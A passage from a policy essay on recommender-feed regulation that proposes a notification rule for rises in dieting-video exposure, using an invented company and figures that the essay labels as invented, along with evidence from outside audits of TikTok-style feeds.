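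Three accounts are too few to show how common this is, especially since the researchers chose to watch sad videos. Amnesty International also ran automated accounts with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, and the share of sad or depressive recommendations more than doubled when the accounts' viewing histories included such videos. The tests are good evidence that a feed can respond this way to a teenager's behaviour, but only internal data could show how many teenagers it happens to.

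Court cases can reveal such data, but they are slow. The American states' case against Meta revealed Instagram's internal surveys, and Meta settled the case five years after the best-known survey.

Fuller publication would let researchers, journalists and affected families check the claims of both companies and regulators. It would also help when a regulator is too cautious or too close to the government. Companies object that rivals could copy their systems and that creators would learn how to evade the safeguards. The second risk is real, because if the invented company published the words its classifier looks for, creators would switch to different ones within a week.

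Publishing the exposure share doesn't carry the same risk. From a chart showing that dieting videos rose from 2% to 4% of views, a rival could learn almost nothing about the model, and creators couldn't learn which phrases to avoid. The company could publish that chart with the written definition and the dates of major changes, while keeping the weights, the classifier and all personal data confidential.

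### A notification rule for the invented feed

None of the duties described so far would make the invented company tell anyone promptly that its dieting share had doubled. The rule proposed here would, and all its figures are invented. The company must notify people outside it if either of these conditions is met:

- The daily share is above 2.5%, staff have confirmed it with fresh human labels, and either the rise has lasted 24 hours since the alarm or extra views since it began have reached 50 million.
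- At least 100,000 more users than usual have a weekly dieting share above 20%.

The second condition covers a rise that can be hard to see in the overall figure. If the share of dieting videos rises to 42% for 1% of the feed's 10 million users and stays at 2% for everyone else, the overall share is only 2.4%.

| Recipient | Deadline after the condition is met | Content | What the recipient can do |
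|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission and the national regulator | 24 hours | The share, start date, extra views, number of heavily exposed users, known or suspected cause, and action so far | Demand records and set a date for returning below the limit |
| The independent auditor | 24 hours | The same notice, with change logs and access to stored models | Check the figures and later the repair, and report directly to the regulator |
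| Users | 3 days | A short message in the app saying which kind of video increased and when, with a link to the controls | Reset their recommendations, limit the topic or complain |
| The public | 7 days | The daily share, the likely cause and the correction, in a public register | Compare the account with outside tests |

Within a month of closing the incident, the company should send the regulator and the auditor a final report and publish a version without confidential details. The message to users should go to all of them. If only the heavily exposed users received it, anyone who saw it on a user's phone could guess that the user might have an eating disorder.

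If the share suddenly rises to 4% and the company demotes the videos within six hours, extra views reach about 5 million and the share falls to about 2.4%. The company doesn't have to notify the regulator, but it should record the incident for its next audit. If nobody acts for 24 hours, extra views reach 20 million, and the company must notify the regulator within another day. In the slow climb over 60 days, the alarm goes off on about day 19, when extra views have already reached about 60 million. The company would have to notify the regulator by about day 20 instead of waiting for the yearly report.

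The running total counts only while the share is above 2.5%, because small errors would otherwise build up. A measurement 0.05 percentage points too high would add 500,000 nonexistent views a day, or 50 million in 100 days.

A company could avoid giving notice by not measuring, so the rule has to require a daily measurement, treat a missing one as a breach and let the auditor test the alarm with altered logs. A company might also confirm readings slowly, so the human labelling that confirms them should have its own deadline, such as 12 hours. Some notices will turn out to be wrong. The company should be able to withdraw these with an explanation and without a penalty, since staff would delay notices if honest mistakes led to fines.

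The EU would need new legislation to impose a notification rule on every very large platform. It could apply the rule to a single company sooner, because Article 71 lets the Commission make a platform's promises binding during proceedings. TikTok, for example, could offer to follow such a rule as part of a settlement over its feed.

The rule also can be enforced only if the company has set a limit, which gives the company a reason to set a loose one or none. Platforms should therefore have to publish a numeric limit for each recommender risk that they rate as medium or higher in their own assessments, and regulators should be able to challenge it. TikTok, for example, has rated the group of risks that includes repetitive content as medium, so it would have to publish a limit on repetition.
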